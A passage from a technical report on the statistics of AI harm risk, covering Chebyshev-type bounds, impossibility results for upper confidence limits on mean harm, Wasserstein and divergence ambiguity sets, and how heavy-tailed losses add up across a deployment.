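With N = 1,000 and λ = 10, the limit on the number of outliers is 11.011 before rounding down, so at most 11 of the 1,001 losses can be outliers. The next loss is therefore an outlier with probability at most 11/1001, or about 1.1%. Chebyshev's inequality with the true mean and variance gives 1%. Stellato and colleagues show that the two bounds agree as N goes to infinity.

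The proof uses only arithmetic on N + 1 numbers, so the population mean and variance don't have to exist. The result therefore holds for the Pareto loss with index 1.5, whose variance is infinite. In a sample of 1,000 such losses with variance 40, ten standard deviations above the mean is about 66 units. The true probability of a loss that large is 0.19%, well below the bound.

The version for several variables suits SB 53's two kinds of harm. The analyst replaces the variance with a covariance matrix and multiplies the limit on the number of outliers by the number of harm variables before rounding. For two kinds of harm with the same N and λ, the bound is 22/1001.

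### What the modified inequality leaves open

The number being rounded down stays above 1 however large λ is, so the bound is never less than 1/(N + 1). With 1,000 losses, the bound falls to 1/1001 at about 32 standard deviations and stays there for all higher thresholds. A regulator who requires a probability of at most one in a million per incident would need a record of about a million incidents, which does not exist for catastrophic harm.

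The inequality's probability is also an average over samples. It covers both the recorded losses and the next one, so a developer with one particular sample may face a higher risk. Suppose a failure mode has a probability of 3 in 100,000. About 5% of samples of 100,000 queries miss it, and after such a sample, the next query triggers the failure with three times the lowest probability the inequality can give. The inequality still holds on average because most samples include the failure, which makes their standard deviations large enough that another such loss is not an outlier.

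In addition, the bound is for one further draw, while a deployed system handles a great many.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Incidents drawn at random without replacement from a fixed log are exchangeable, even though each draw affects the next. But if a developer updates the model after the test, or releases it to a different group of users, they have no reason to treat the next loss as exchangeable with the recorded ones.

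Exchangeable losses can also depend on each other so strongly that more data adds no information about the mean. *Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities* (Ramdas and Manole, 2023) gives the extreme case, in which all the observations are copies of one random number, so the average of a thousand is no closer to the population mean than a single observation. For this reason, the paper's version of Chebyshev's inequality for exchangeable data, which uses a known variance, does not improve with the sample size.

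### A confidence region for the moments

To get below 1/(N + 1), an analyst can try to limit the true mean and variance themselves. Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, do this with an ambiguity set in which both the shape of the distribution and its moments are uncertain. For a single harm variable, the set contains every distribution that satisfies

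(μ − m)² ≤ γ₁s² and E[(X − m)²] ≤ γ₂s².

The first condition limits how far the true mean can be from the sample mean, and the second limits how much the true spread can exceed the sample's. The analyst calculates γ₁ and γ₂ from the sample size and the desired confidence. As the sample grows, γ₁ approaches 0 and γ₂ approaches 1.

Applying Markov's inequality to (X − m)² gives, for every distribution in the set and every t above m,

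P(X ≥ t) ≤ γ₂s²/(t − m)².

This bound is nearly the plug-in bound with the sample variance multiplied by a safety factor. If the ambiguity set contains the true distribution with 95% confidence, the bound is valid with at least 95% confidence. It can fall below 1/(N + 1), and it applies to the particular sample in hand except in the 5% of cases where the set misses the true distribution. According to *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (Van Parys and Zwart, 2026), the early statistical justification for distributionally robust methods used ambiguity sets as confidence sets in this way.

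Delage and Ye's confidence statement assumes a known number R such that no outcome is more than R true standard deviations from the mean. No such number exists for a heavy-tailed loss such as a Pareto. A ceiling on losses would supply one, but R could be very large, and the sample size that the theorem requires grows with the fourth power of R. In the example of the failure mode with a loss of 1,000 units, R is about 300, so the developer would need more than 8 billion queries. With 100,000 queries, the theorem gives no confidence region.

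The developer also cannot learn R from the test. In the 37% of tests that miss the failure mode, the largest loss is 10 units, so R appears to be about 10.

### Why the data cannot supply an upper limit on the mean

A different proof could reduce the number of queries, but any proof needs some assumption about the tail. A theorem in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) implies that, for a harm with no known maximum, no method can compute a finite upper confidence limit for the mean from a sample and be right 95% of the time for every distribution with a finite mean.

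Let P be any harm distribution, and suppose a method gives a finite upper limit for its mean. Now suppose the losses come from a mixture instead, where each loss is a huge number L with probability ε and otherwise comes from P. If ε is small enough, a sample of n losses from the mixture almost certainly contains no L, so it looks like a sample from P and the method gives the same limit. But the mixture's mean is at least εL, which exceeds the limit if L is large enough. The method is then almost always wrong about the mixture. To be right 95% of the time for every distribution, it would have to give an infinite limit in at least 95% of the samples from P.

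*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024), on checking computer models by simulation, uses a similar construction. An event with probability τ and value v/τ adds v to the mean, however small τ is. For example, a test of 100,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing an event that has a one-in-10-million chance of occurring on each query. If that event causes 10 billion units of harm, it adds 1,000 units to the mean harm per query.

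Assuming that the variance is finite does not help, because the mixture has a finite variance whenever P does. The theorem therefore also holds for the class of all distributions with finite variance. An analyst needs to assume a specific number, such as a maximum loss or an upper limit on the variance. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*, for instance, construct confidence intervals for the mean by assuming that the data lie in a known range. The variance is no easier to limit than the mean, because the theorem also rules out an upper confidence limit for the variance (Chen 2023, *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*).

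None of this contradicts Saw, Yang and Mo's inequality, which limits the probability of an outlier. A huge loss that occurs with probability ε can change that probability by at most ε, though it can change the mean or variance by any amount.

### A lower limit is possible

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the theorem for quantities that are unbounded in both directions, where a confidence interval for the mean cannot have finite length. Harm cannot be negative, so an unobserved extreme value can only raise its mean, and a lower confidence limit is possible without any assumption about the tail.

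Gat constructs a lower confidence limit for the mean. For each observed value, the method finds the highest probability of a smaller value that is consistent with the sample. The limit is the lowest mean compatible with all these probabilities. Gat applied the method to a disputed survey of violent deaths in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, using counts from 47 clusters of 40 households. The average was 6.4 deaths per cluster. At 97.5% confidence, the usual formula based on the Gaussian distribution gives a lower limit of 4.0, while two versions of Gat's method give 2.3 and 2.8. Dropping the Gaussian approximation therefore lowered the limit by roughly 30% to 40%.

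Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, prove a more powerful result for a test that resembles a bet. To test whether the mean is at most μ₀, the analyst chooses a stake b between 0 and 1 and multiplies together the factors 1 + b(x/μ₀ − 1) for all the observed losses x. If the mean is at most μ₀, the product averages at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 20 in at most 5% of samples. Zhu and Duchi show that the 5% limit still holds when the analyst picks the most favourable stake after seeing the data, as Wang and Zhao conjectured in 2003.

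If ten incidents each cause a loss of exactly 3 units, the best stake is 1 and the product is (3/μ₀)^10, which reaches 20 if μ₀ is 2.2 or less. The analyst can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the mean loss is above 2.2 units. A regulator could use this result to show that a system's average harm exceeds a permitted level. To show that the average is below that level, a developer would need the upper limit that Bahadur and Savage ruled out.

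### Estimating the mean with finite variance

The mean is fairly easy to estimate if the analyst knows an upper limit on the variance. The median-of-means method divides the sample into k equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. It is a better choice than the sample mean, because one huge loss can make the sample mean far too high.

By Chebyshev's inequality, a block average lies more than 2σ√(k/n) from the true mean with probability at most one quarter. The median can be that far off only if at least half of the blocks are. If the losses are independent, the probability of this is at most e^(−k/8). Setting k to 8 ln(1/δ) therefore gives an error of at most

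2σ√(8 ln(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Apart from the constant, this is what the sample mean achieves for Gaussian data, as Van Parys and Zwart note.

Consider 10,000 losses from the Pareto distribution with index 3, and let δ be one in a million. With 111 blocks of 90 losses, the error is at most 0.18 units. For the ordinary sample mean, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 8.7 units at the same confidence. (If the variance is infinite, other estimators of the mean still work, but their errors shrink more slowly.)

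The formula contains σ, so an analyst who wants a confidence limit still needs to know something about the variance. Van Parys and Zwart make this objection to median-of-means and several similar estimators. A better estimate of the mean also hardly affects a two-moment bound at high thresholds. At 1,000 units, an error of 0.18 in the mean changes Cantelli's bound by less than 0.05%, whereas estimating the variance at half its true value halves the bound.

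### Why the variance needs four moments

The variance depends on the average of X², which can be estimated like any other mean, with X² as the variable. The methods above work well for this only if X² has a finite variance. That requires a finite average of X⁴, which for a power law means a tail index above 4.

The kurtosis κ measures how hard the estimation is. It is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by σ⁴, and it equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution. A calculation in *Adaptive Neyman Allocation* (2023), a paper on the design of experiments, shows that the sample variance has a standard deviation of about σ²√((κ − 1)/n). An error of 10% therefore takes about 100(κ − 1) observations. Using the kurtosis formula for the lognormal in *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018), this gives:

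| Distribution | Kurtosis | Losses needed for a 10% error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 3 | 200 |
| Lognormal, log-standard-deviation 1 | 114 | 11,000 |
| Lognormal, log-standard-deviation 2 | 9.2 million | 920 million |
| Lognormal, log-standard-deviation 3 | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ | 4.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Pareto, index 3 | infinite | formula does not apply |

The square of the Pareto loss with index 3 is also Pareto, with index 1.5. The error in the sample variance of the loss therefore shrinks like n^(−1/3), so reducing the error tenfold takes a thousand times as much data. Most samples underestimate the variance, and a few that contain a very large loss greatly overestimate it. These errors matter little at high thresholds, because Cantelli's bound is so loose for this distribution. At 100 units, the plug-in bound would still be valid if the sample variance were one-fiftieth of the true variance.

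Analysts often judge the error of an estimate with the bootstrap, drawing many new samples from the recorded losses to see how much the estimate changes. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, shows that this can fail for the mean of a variable with infinite variance. Even as the sample grows, the spread of the bootstrap results still depends on which values happened to be in it. The Pareto loss with index 3 has finite variance, but its square has infinite variance, so the bootstrap is unreliable for the sample variance of the loss.

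If the data have at least four finite moments, much better estimators exist. *Improved covariance estimation* (2022) presents a covariance matrix estimator whose error rates match those the usual estimator achieves on Gaussian data, if the higher moments are not too large relative to the variance. For the mean, *Can we have it all?* (Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, 2025) widens the usual Gaussian confidence intervals so that they hold at every sample size, and requires only a bound on the kurtosis.

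Such a limit also leads to a valid upper limit on the variance. *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling* (2012) uses the kurtosis to bound how far the sample variance can stray from the truth. If the analyst applies Cantelli's inequality to s² itself, then with probability at least 1 − δ, approximately,

σ² ≤ s²/(1 − √((κ − 1)(1 − δ)/(δn))),

as long as the square root is below 1. With 100,000 queries, a kurtosis of at most 100 and 95% confidence, the true variance is at most 16% above the sample variance. A developer could put this higher figure into Cantelli's inequality and have a bound that accounts for the error in the variance.

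A kurtosis limit of 100 is hard to justify. When an event of probability p accounts for most of the variance, the kurtosis is roughly 1/p. For the failure mode with probability 10⁻⁵, it is about 83,000, so a developer who assumes a kurtosis of at most 100 has ruled out that failure mode before testing. With the correct kurtosis, the formula gives no bound until the developer has tested about 1.6 million queries, by which time the failure would have occurred about 16 times.

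## Do Wasserstein ambiguity sets cope better with heavy tails?

Wasserstein ambiguity sets cope better with heavy tails in some ways but not others. Such a set contains every distribution close enough to the recorded losses, where closeness depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The simplest version allows for harms with infinite variance, which a two-moment bound does not. But this version gives very high bounds on the rarest harms, and the right size for the set still depends on an assumption about the tail.

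### Distance as the cost of moving probability

Kuhn and colleagues picture two probability distributions as piles of sand. A transport plan specifies how much sand goes from each place to each other place to turn one pile into the other. For harms, a plan is a joint distribution of two losses, X from the first distribution and Y from the second. The Wasserstein distance of order p, for p of at least 1, is the cost of the cheapest plan:

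W_p = (min E[|X − Y|^p])^(1/p).

For losses on a single scale, the optimal transport plan pairs the smallest loss in one distribution with the smallest in the other, the next with the next, and so on. *Tight Bounds for a Class of Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Risk Measures* (Singh and Zhang, 2020) gives the general formula. Suppose four recorded losses are 1, 1, 2 and 4 units, and an alternative distribution has 1, 2, 2 and 7. The paired differences are 0, 1, 0 and 3. The order-1 distance is their average, which is 1. The order-2 distance is the square root of the average squared difference, about 1.6.

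Higher-order Wasserstein distances give more weight to long moves. Moving one of 1,000 recorded losses by 100 units counts as a distance of 0.1 in order 1 and 3.2 in order 2.

A Wasserstein ball of radius δ contains all distributions within distance δ of a reference distribution. The reference is usually P_n, which gives each of the n recorded losses a weight of 1/n. For the same radius, a ball of higher order is smaller.

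### A bound on the tail probability

Suppose the true distribution lies in a ball of order p and radius δ around the data. Let the cheapest plan pair a true loss X with a recorded loss Y, and choose any level s below the threshold t. If X is at least t, then either Y is above s, or X and Y are at least t − s apart. Markov's inequality, applied to |X − Y|^p, limits the probability of such a large gap to (δ/(t − s))^p. So

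P(X ≥ t) ≤ P_n(X > s) + (δ/(t − s))^p.

If s is the largest recorded loss, the first term is zero. The bound then falls like 1/t for order 1 and like 1/t² for order 2.

This gives the order-1 bound an advantage over the plug-in bound when the variance is infinite. With 1,000 losses from the Pareto distribution with index 1.5, the order-1 distance between the data and the truth averages about 0.5 units, so a ball of radius 1 contains the truth in most samples. If the largest recorded loss is 100 units and the sample variance is 40, the bounds are:

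| Threshold (units) | True probability | Plug-in bound | Order-1 bound, radius 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 900 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 25 billion | 1 in 1 million |

The order-1 bound stays valid at every threshold because it falls more slowly than the true tail. But it is about 35 times too high at 1,000 units and 1,000 times too high at a million.

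### The worst-case average of the worst cases

The corresponding formula for CVaR is

worst-case CVaR_β = reference CVaR_β + δβ^(−1/p).

To see why, we can consider the worst fraction β of cases for X. The paired recorded losses Y in those cases average at most the reference CVaR. Even if the whole transport budget went on those cases, the average of |X − Y|^p over them would be δ^p/β, so the average gap between X and Y is at most δβ^(−1/p).

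Increasing each of the worst fraction β of the reference losses by δβ^(−1/p) gives a distribution that reaches this limit. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) shows that this is the only worst-case distribution when the reference distribution is continuous and p is above 1.

With order 2, the added term is δ/√β. The worst-case CVaR from a known mean and variance also grows like 1/√β, with the standard deviation σ in place of δ. So at small β, an order-2 ball gives a tighter bound than the mean and variance do if its radius δ is smaller than σ.

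### Why order 2 brings the variance back

This similarity has a geometric explanation. For any plan, with means μ and m and standard deviations σ and s for X and Y,

E[(X − Y)²] = (μ − m)² + σ² + s² − 2Cov(X, Y).

The covariance is at most σs, so the order-2 distance is at least √((μ − m)² + (σ − s)²). This is the one-dimensional case of the Gelbrich bound, which Kuhn and colleagues prove for means and covariance matrices in any dimension.

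Every distribution in an order-2 ball therefore has a mean and standard deviation close to those of the reference. The ball lies inside a larger set that restricts only those two numbers. Maximising the two-moment CVaR formula over this larger set gives

m + s√((1 − β)/β) + δ/√β.

The last term is the same one that the ball adds. The bounds differ only in their starting point, which is the CVaR of the recorded losses for the ball and the plug-in bound for the larger set. The ball can give a smaller bound because it uses more information about the data, but both methods need a finite variance.

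A distribution with an infinite p-th moment is infinitely far, in Wasserstein distance of order p, from any finite collection of recorded losses, so an ambiguity set of order p centred on those losses excludes it at any finite radius. *Approximation rate in Wasserstein distance of probability measures on the real line* (2020) includes this fact about distance in its study of equally weighted points. With a tail index of 1.5, the analyst can use only orders below 1.5, which excludes order 2.

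The CVaR formula fails in the same way. With index 1.5, the true CVaR is 3β^(−2/3), which exceeds any multiple of β^(−1/2) as β shrinks toward zero. For an order-2 radius of 30 units, the formula is too low once β falls below about one in a million. At one in a billion, it gives about a third of the true value.

### How large does the ball have to be?

The bounds hold if the true distribution is inside the ball, so the method depends on choosing a large enough radius. The best-known guarantee comes from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*. They assume that for some a > 1,

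E[exp(X^a)] < ∞.

This is a demanding condition. It rules out the power law and the lognormal, and even the exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed. Under this assumption, the radius that gives confidence 1 − η for a single kind of harm is

δ = √(log(c₁/η)/(c₂n))

once n is large enough. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on a and on the value of the expectation above.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn find this radius larger than necessary. In practice, they recommend choosing the radius by bootstrapping or cross-validation, which tests candidate radii on data left out of the original calculation. But both methods resample the same data, so they can't reveal a failure mode that never occurred in it.

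In the earlier example, a rare failure causes a loss of 1,000 units with probability 10⁻⁵. In a test of 100,000 queries, ordinary sampling error puts the data at an order-1 distance of about 0.0025 from the distribution of ordinary losses. If the test misses the rare failure, the distance to the true distribution is at least 0.01, because a probability of 10⁻⁵ has to move almost 1,000 units. A developer who chose the radius from the variation within the data would probably make it too small.

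When the light-tail condition fails, weaker results are available. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) bounds the average distance between the empirical and true distributions using only a finite moment of order higher than p. It also shows that this distance shrinks slowly under power laws. In a fixed share of samples of size n, no loss exceeds n^(1/α), the typical size of the largest one, but the true distribution has probability of about 1/n beyond twice that level. Any transport plan must move this probability a distance of at least about n^(1/α), so the average order-1 distance shrinks no faster than n^(1/α − 1). With a tail index α of 1.5, this rate is n^(−1/3).

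Their results give the following rates for the two versions of the running example:

| Tail index | Order | Distance shrinks like | Data needed to halve it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| 3 | 2 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times as much |
| 1.5 | 1 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |
| 1.5 | 2 | always infinite | impossible |

Van Parys and Zwart cite an older result that, if the tail is heavy enough, the radius of a Wasserstein ball with guaranteed coverage may have to shrink arbitrarily slowly as the sample grows.

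The average distance also doesn't provide a confidence level. Fournier and Guillin prove a sharper bound on the probability of a large distance, but if only power moments are finite, it requires a finite moment of order greater than 2p. For p = 1, this is slightly more than a finite variance. If the variance is infinite, an analyst can still use Markov's inequality, which gives 95% confidence for a radius 20 times the average distance. With 1,000 losses and a tail index of 1.5, that radius is about 10 units.

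Even this calculation depends on the size of the higher moment, which appears in Fournier and Guillin's bound on the average distance and cannot be determined from the data. This dependence is unavoidable. Every distribution in an order-1 ball has a mean of at most m + δ, so a radius with guaranteed coverage for all distributions with a finite mean would make m + δ an upper confidence limit for the mean, which Bahadur and Savage's theorem rules out. An assumption about a moment of order 1.4, for example, is weaker than one about the variance, but the analyst still has to choose a value for that moment.

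### The price at extreme levels

Suppose the radius is known. How much does the ball raise the estimate of risk? Deo's answer for a power law with tail index α above p is that, as β goes to zero,

log(worst-case CVaR)/log(reference CVaR) → α/p.

This is because the reference CVaR grows like β^(−1/α), while the added term grows like β^(−1/p). With index α = 3 and order p = 1, the rates are β^(−1/3) and β^(−1). Deo calculates that the ratio of logarithms is infinite for light tails such as the Gaussian. Their CVaR grows more slowly than any power of 1/β, so the method is most overcautious for them.

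Suppose the loss is Pareto with index 3, the order-1 Wasserstein ball has a radius of 0.01 units, and the CVaR level is one in a million. The reference CVaR is 150 units. The ball adds 0.01/10⁻⁶, or 10,000 units, so the worst-case CVaR is 10,150 units. If a unit is a million dollars, the average loss across the worst millionth of outcomes is $150 million under the reference distribution and up to about $10 billion under other distributions in the ball.

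A radius of 0.01 is not extravagant. It is roughly the average order-1 distance between this Pareto distribution and a sample of 20,000 losses. The typical order-2 distance for a sample of that size is about 0.25. Using these radii for balls around the Pareto distribution itself gives:

| Worst fraction β | True CVaR | Order 1, radius 0.01 | Order 2, radius 0.25 | Known mean and variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
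| 1% | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| 0.1% | 15 | 25 | 23 | 29 |
| 0.01% | 32 | 132 | 57 | 88 |
| 1 in a million | 150 | 10,150 | 400 | 868 |

The order-1 ball is the best of the three at 1% and by far the worst at one in a million. The order-2 ball does well throughout because its radius is less than a third of the standard deviation. However, these radii are typical distances, and a radius with a confidence guarantee would be larger. The order-2 figures would also be invalid if the true tail index were 1.5.

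Deo notes that using a smaller ball for rarer events would keep the added term in proportion, but that the right radius would then depend on both the level and the tail. To add no more than 150 units at one in a million, the order-1 radius must be at most 0.00015. The analyst would need almost 100 million recorded losses for the distance to be that small on average.

The expected excess over a level k has the same problem. Moving a tiny amount of probability very far out raises the expected excess by almost δ, however high k is. With a radius of 0.01, the worst-case expected excess over k = 100 units is therefore about 0.01 units per incident. The insurer in the earlier example would set aside about $10,000 per incident, compared with $1,900 under Scarf's bound.

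### The order acts as an assumed tail index

Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, take a heavy-tailed reference distribution and find the highest probability of exceeding each threshold t over all distributions in a Wasserstein ball of radius δ around it. For an ordinary order-1 ball, this worst-case probability behaves like δ/t at high thresholds, so its tail index is 1 whatever the index of the reference.

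For the Pareto loss with index 3 and a Wasserstein radius of 0.01, the worst-case probability of exceeding 1,000 units is about 1 in 100,000, about 13 times Cantelli's bound of 1 in 1.3 million.

An example from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn shows why. The reference loss is always zero, and a second distribution has a loss of ρ with probability δ/ρ and zero otherwise. The order-1 Wasserstein distance between the two is δ for every ρ above δ, because the probability of the loss falls in proportion to its size. But the average of X² under the second distribution is δρ, which grows without limit as ρ increases, so even a tiny order-1 ball puts no limit on the variance.

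This is consistent with Deo's result that the worst distribution for CVaR has the same tail index as the reference. Deo fixes one level β and finds a single distribution, whose worst losses are all larger than the reference's by the same amount. That shift does not change how fast the tail falls at higher thresholds. Birghila and colleagues solve a new problem at every threshold, so their curve combines the tails of many distributions. A loss that followed the whole curve would have an infinite mean, although every distribution in the ball has a finite one. Similarly, the worst-case curve for the two-moment bounds has index 2, so a loss that followed it would have an infinite variance.

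Birghila and colleagues also raise losses to a power r before measuring distance, so that losses x and y are |x^r − y^r| apart. If r is below the reference distribution's tail index, the worst-case tail falls like δ/t^r, so choosing the distance means choosing the worst-case tail index. Setting r = 2 gives the 1/t² decay of Cantelli's bound, while r = 1 gives a much more cautious bound that covers any tail with a finite mean.

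### Alternatives to the ordinary distance

A φ-divergence measures how much one distribution rescales the probabilities of another. For example, the chi-squared divergence averages ½(r − 1)², where r is the new probability of an outcome divided by the old one. Deo studies divergences in which the function being averaged grows like r^k for large r, with k above 1. A ball of any positive radius around a power law with index α then contains power laws with indices down to just above α(k − 1)/k.

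For the chi-squared divergence, k is 2 and the index can fall by almost half, so a ball around the Pareto loss with index 3 contains losses with indices just above 1.5, which have infinite variance. On the logarithmic scale, the worst-case CVaR grows like the square of the reference CVaR, or β^(−2/3), which is slower than the 1/β growth for an order-1 Wasserstein ball. If the reference index is between 1 and 2, the ball includes distributions with an infinite mean, and the worst-case CVaR is infinite. For a Gaussian reference, the CVaR rises only by a factor of √2 in the limit.

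Divergence balls of this kind have another drawback. Since they only rescale probabilities, a ball around the recorded losses contains no loss larger than the largest one on record. The analyst has to fit a tail model first and use it as the reference. (Deo proposes a different set, calibrated to an estimated tail index, to avoid the inflation.)

Li and Mao (2022), in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, try to require only a finite first moment without accepting such a large ball. They object that balls of order 2 and above exclude every distribution with infinite variance. They therefore replace the average transport distance with its CVaR, for instance the average distance moved by the 1% of probability that moves farthest. This CVaR is finite whenever the mean is.

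In their example, the reference is a loss that is always zero, and the ambiguity set contains the distributions within 0.1 units of it. Under the ordinary order-1 distance, a Pareto distribution that starts at zero and has index 1.5 is in the set if its mean is at most 0.1. Under the CVaR version at 1%, its mean must be at most about 0.003. The set still includes distributions with infinite variance, but the bulk of each must stay much closer to zero.

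The new distance still inflates the CVaR at extreme levels. At levels β below 1%, a ball of radius δ in the CVaR version adds 0.01δ/β to the CVaR. Li and Mao's coverage guarantee also requires a radius about 100 times larger than for the ordinary distance, which cancels the factor of 0.01. The guarantee relies on the same light-tail assumption as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's, so it does not cover the heavy-tailed distributions that the new distance allows.

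### The case for Wasserstein sets

Despite these problems, Wasserstein sets have advantages at moderate levels. They use the whole sample, not just its mean and variance, and Kuhn and colleagues note that a Wasserstein ball can shrink towards the true distribution as data accumulate. Knowing the mean and variance exactly would still leave the gaps in the table above.

A bound can also be valid when the ball doesn't contain the true distribution. In an order-1 ball, the highest possible mean harm is m + δ, which is too low only if the sample mean is more than δ below the true mean. Van Parys and Zwart calculate that, with n losses from the Pareto distribution with index 3, the probability of a shortfall of 0.3 units or more falls like e^(−0.19n). With 100 losses, it is less than one in 100 million. A sample may miss the rare large losses, but they contribute so little to this distribution's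 mean that their absence doesn't matter much. The probability would fall far more slowly for a system with a rare, very damaging failure mode.

The ball can also cover a change between testing and deployment. If the deployment distribution is within η of the test distribution, a radius of δ + η covers both the sampling error and the change. With the order-1 distance, η = 0.01 allows every loss to be 0.01 units larger, or one incident in 10,000 to be 100 units worse.

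In the running example, the Pareto distribution with index 1.5 has larger losses than the one with index 3 at every quantile, so the order-1 distance between them is the difference in their means, 1.5 units. A developer who tested a system with index 3 could therefore cover a change to index 1.5 with a radius of 1.5. At a level of 1%, the resulting CVaR bound is 157 units, about 2.4 times the true value of 65 after the change. At a level of one in a million, the bound is about 1.5 million units, about 50 times the true value. With the order-2 distance, no finite radius would cover the change.

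Finally, the calculations are manageable. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that finding the worst case over an order-1 ball often reduces to a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Singh and Zhang combine an order-2 ball with a known mean and variance, and give a polynomial-time method for computing the resulting versions of Cantelli's and Scarf's bounds. Adding the ball never raises the two-moment bound, because it can only remove distributions from the set. But the combined bound is valid only if the mean and variance are right and the ball contains the true distribution.

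## What happens when harms add up over a deployment or are correlated?

Over a long deployment, the largest harm will almost certainly exceed anything seen in testing, because there are far more uses than tests. If harms are independent, a bound based on the mean and variance still holds for their total, although with heavy tails an unusually large total usually comes from one event. Correlation is a more serious problem because even a very weak correlation can make the total many times more variable, and tests of a single model version may not reveal the correlation.

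### The largest future loss

Suppose a developer runs N tests and users then run the system M times. If the losses are exchangeable and continuous, so that no two are equal, the largest of all N + M losses is equally likely to be any one of them. Therefore

P(largest future loss > largest tested loss) = M/(N + M).

With a million tests and a billion uses, this probability is 99.9%. To keep it below 5%, the developer would have to withdraw the system after about 52,000 uses. For a single future loss, the formula gives 1/(N + 1), the same floor as in Saw, Yang and Mo's inequality.

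*Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) proves that, when losses are independent, the probability that a new loss stays below the largest of N recorded losses varies from sample to sample in the same way for every continuous distribution. The formula therefore holds whatever the shape of that distribution, even if its variance is infinite.

Most queries cause no loss, so many losses tie at zero. Ties can only make a strictly larger future loss less likely, so M/(N + M) is still an upper limit on its probability. Counting only incidents barely changes the result. If one query in a thousand causes an incident, the test contains about 1,000 incidents and the deployment about a million, and the probability is again 99.9%.

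The tail determines how much larger the future maximum loss will be. The largest of n Pareto losses with tail index α grows like n^(1/α), so a thousand times as many losses typically means a maximum 10 times as large when α is 3, and 100 times as large when α is 1.5.

### Totals and the single big jump

An insurer or a regulator may care more about the total harm in a year than about the worst incident. For independent harms the variances add up, so the total S of n harms has mean nμ and variance nσ². Cantelli's inequality then gives, for every x > 0,

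P(S ≥ nμ + x) ≤ nσ²/(nσ² + x²).

Rujeerapaiboon, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016) point out in *Chebyshev Inequalities for Products of Random Variables* that this bound is the best possible if we know only the harms' mean and variance and that they are uncorrelated. If the harms meet the stronger condition of independence and have the same distribution, their total is approximately Gaussian near its mean, by the central limit theorem.

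Far above the mean, the Gaussian approximation fails for heavy tails, and a different rule takes over:

P(S > nμ + x) ≈ n·P(X > x).

Mathematicians call this the principle of the single big jump. The factor n arises because one huge loss makes the total large, and any of the n events can cause that loss, as Denisov, Dieker and Shneer (2008) explain in *Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality*. For a power law with index α above 2, the rule becomes accurate as n grows, provided x is above about σ√((α − 2)n ln n). This is Nagaev's theorem, a classical result stated in *Large deviations for the branching random walk with heavy-tailed associated random walk* (Stonner, 2026).

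Take 10,000 incidents with Pareto losses of index 3. The expected total is 15,000 units, its standard deviation is 87 units, and the rule should apply to excesses above roughly 260 units. For an excess of more than 1,000 units, the three methods give very different answers:

| Method | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Gaussian approximation | less than 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Single big jump | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cantelli's inequality | at most 1 in 134 |

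The second figure is close to the true probability. It is also the probability that at least one of the 10,000 incidents exceeds 1,000 units, so limiting the annual excess is nearly the same here as limiting the worst incident. Two incidents of more than 500 units each would also produce such an excess, but that is about 3,000 times less likely.

Cantelli's bound is about 750 times the true probability, as it was for a single incident at the same threshold. The bound and the true probability both contain the factor n, which cancels in their ratio.

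Denisov and colleagues show that the rule can also hold when the variance is infinite, if the mean is finite and the excess is at least a fixed multiple of n. The probability that 10,000 incidents cause at least twice their expected total is about 1 in 520 with an index of 1.5 and about 1 in 340 million with an index of 3.

### When pooling reduces risk

Insurers pool many risks so that good and bad results balance out. Whether this works for heavy-tailed harms depends on the mean. Setting x = nz in the big-jump rule gives the probability that the average of n losses exceeds its expected value by z:

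P(average > μ + z) ≈ n·P(X > nz) = n^(1 − α) z^(−α).

If α is above 1, this probability falls as the pool grows, at a rate that depends heavily on α. Making the pool 100 times as large makes a given excess 10,000 times less likely if α is 3, but only 10 times less likely if α is 1.5. Cantelli's inequality implies a hundredfold reduction, which is cautious when α is 3. When α is 1.5, an analyst who wrongly assumed a finite variance would expect far too much from pooling.

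*Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2025) gives a general argument for pooling losses when the mean is finite. The average of several independent losses has the same mean as one of them picked at random, but it is less variable, so its expected excess over any level is no higher.

When the index is below 1, the mean is infinite, the exponent 1 − α is positive, and pooling makes large averages more likely. With an index of 0.5, one Pareto loss has a 10% chance of exceeding 100 units, while the average of two has a 14% chance. Vincent credits Embrechts and colleagues with proving this two-loss case in 2002, and Ibragimov with proving a similar result in 2005 for another family of infinite-mean distributions. A recent proof by Chen and colleagues covers every Pareto distribution with an index of at most 1, every threshold and every way of dividing the exposure. *Distributionally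 Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019) also places the reversal at a shape parameter of 1, and adds that covering such losses in the long run would take infinite capital.

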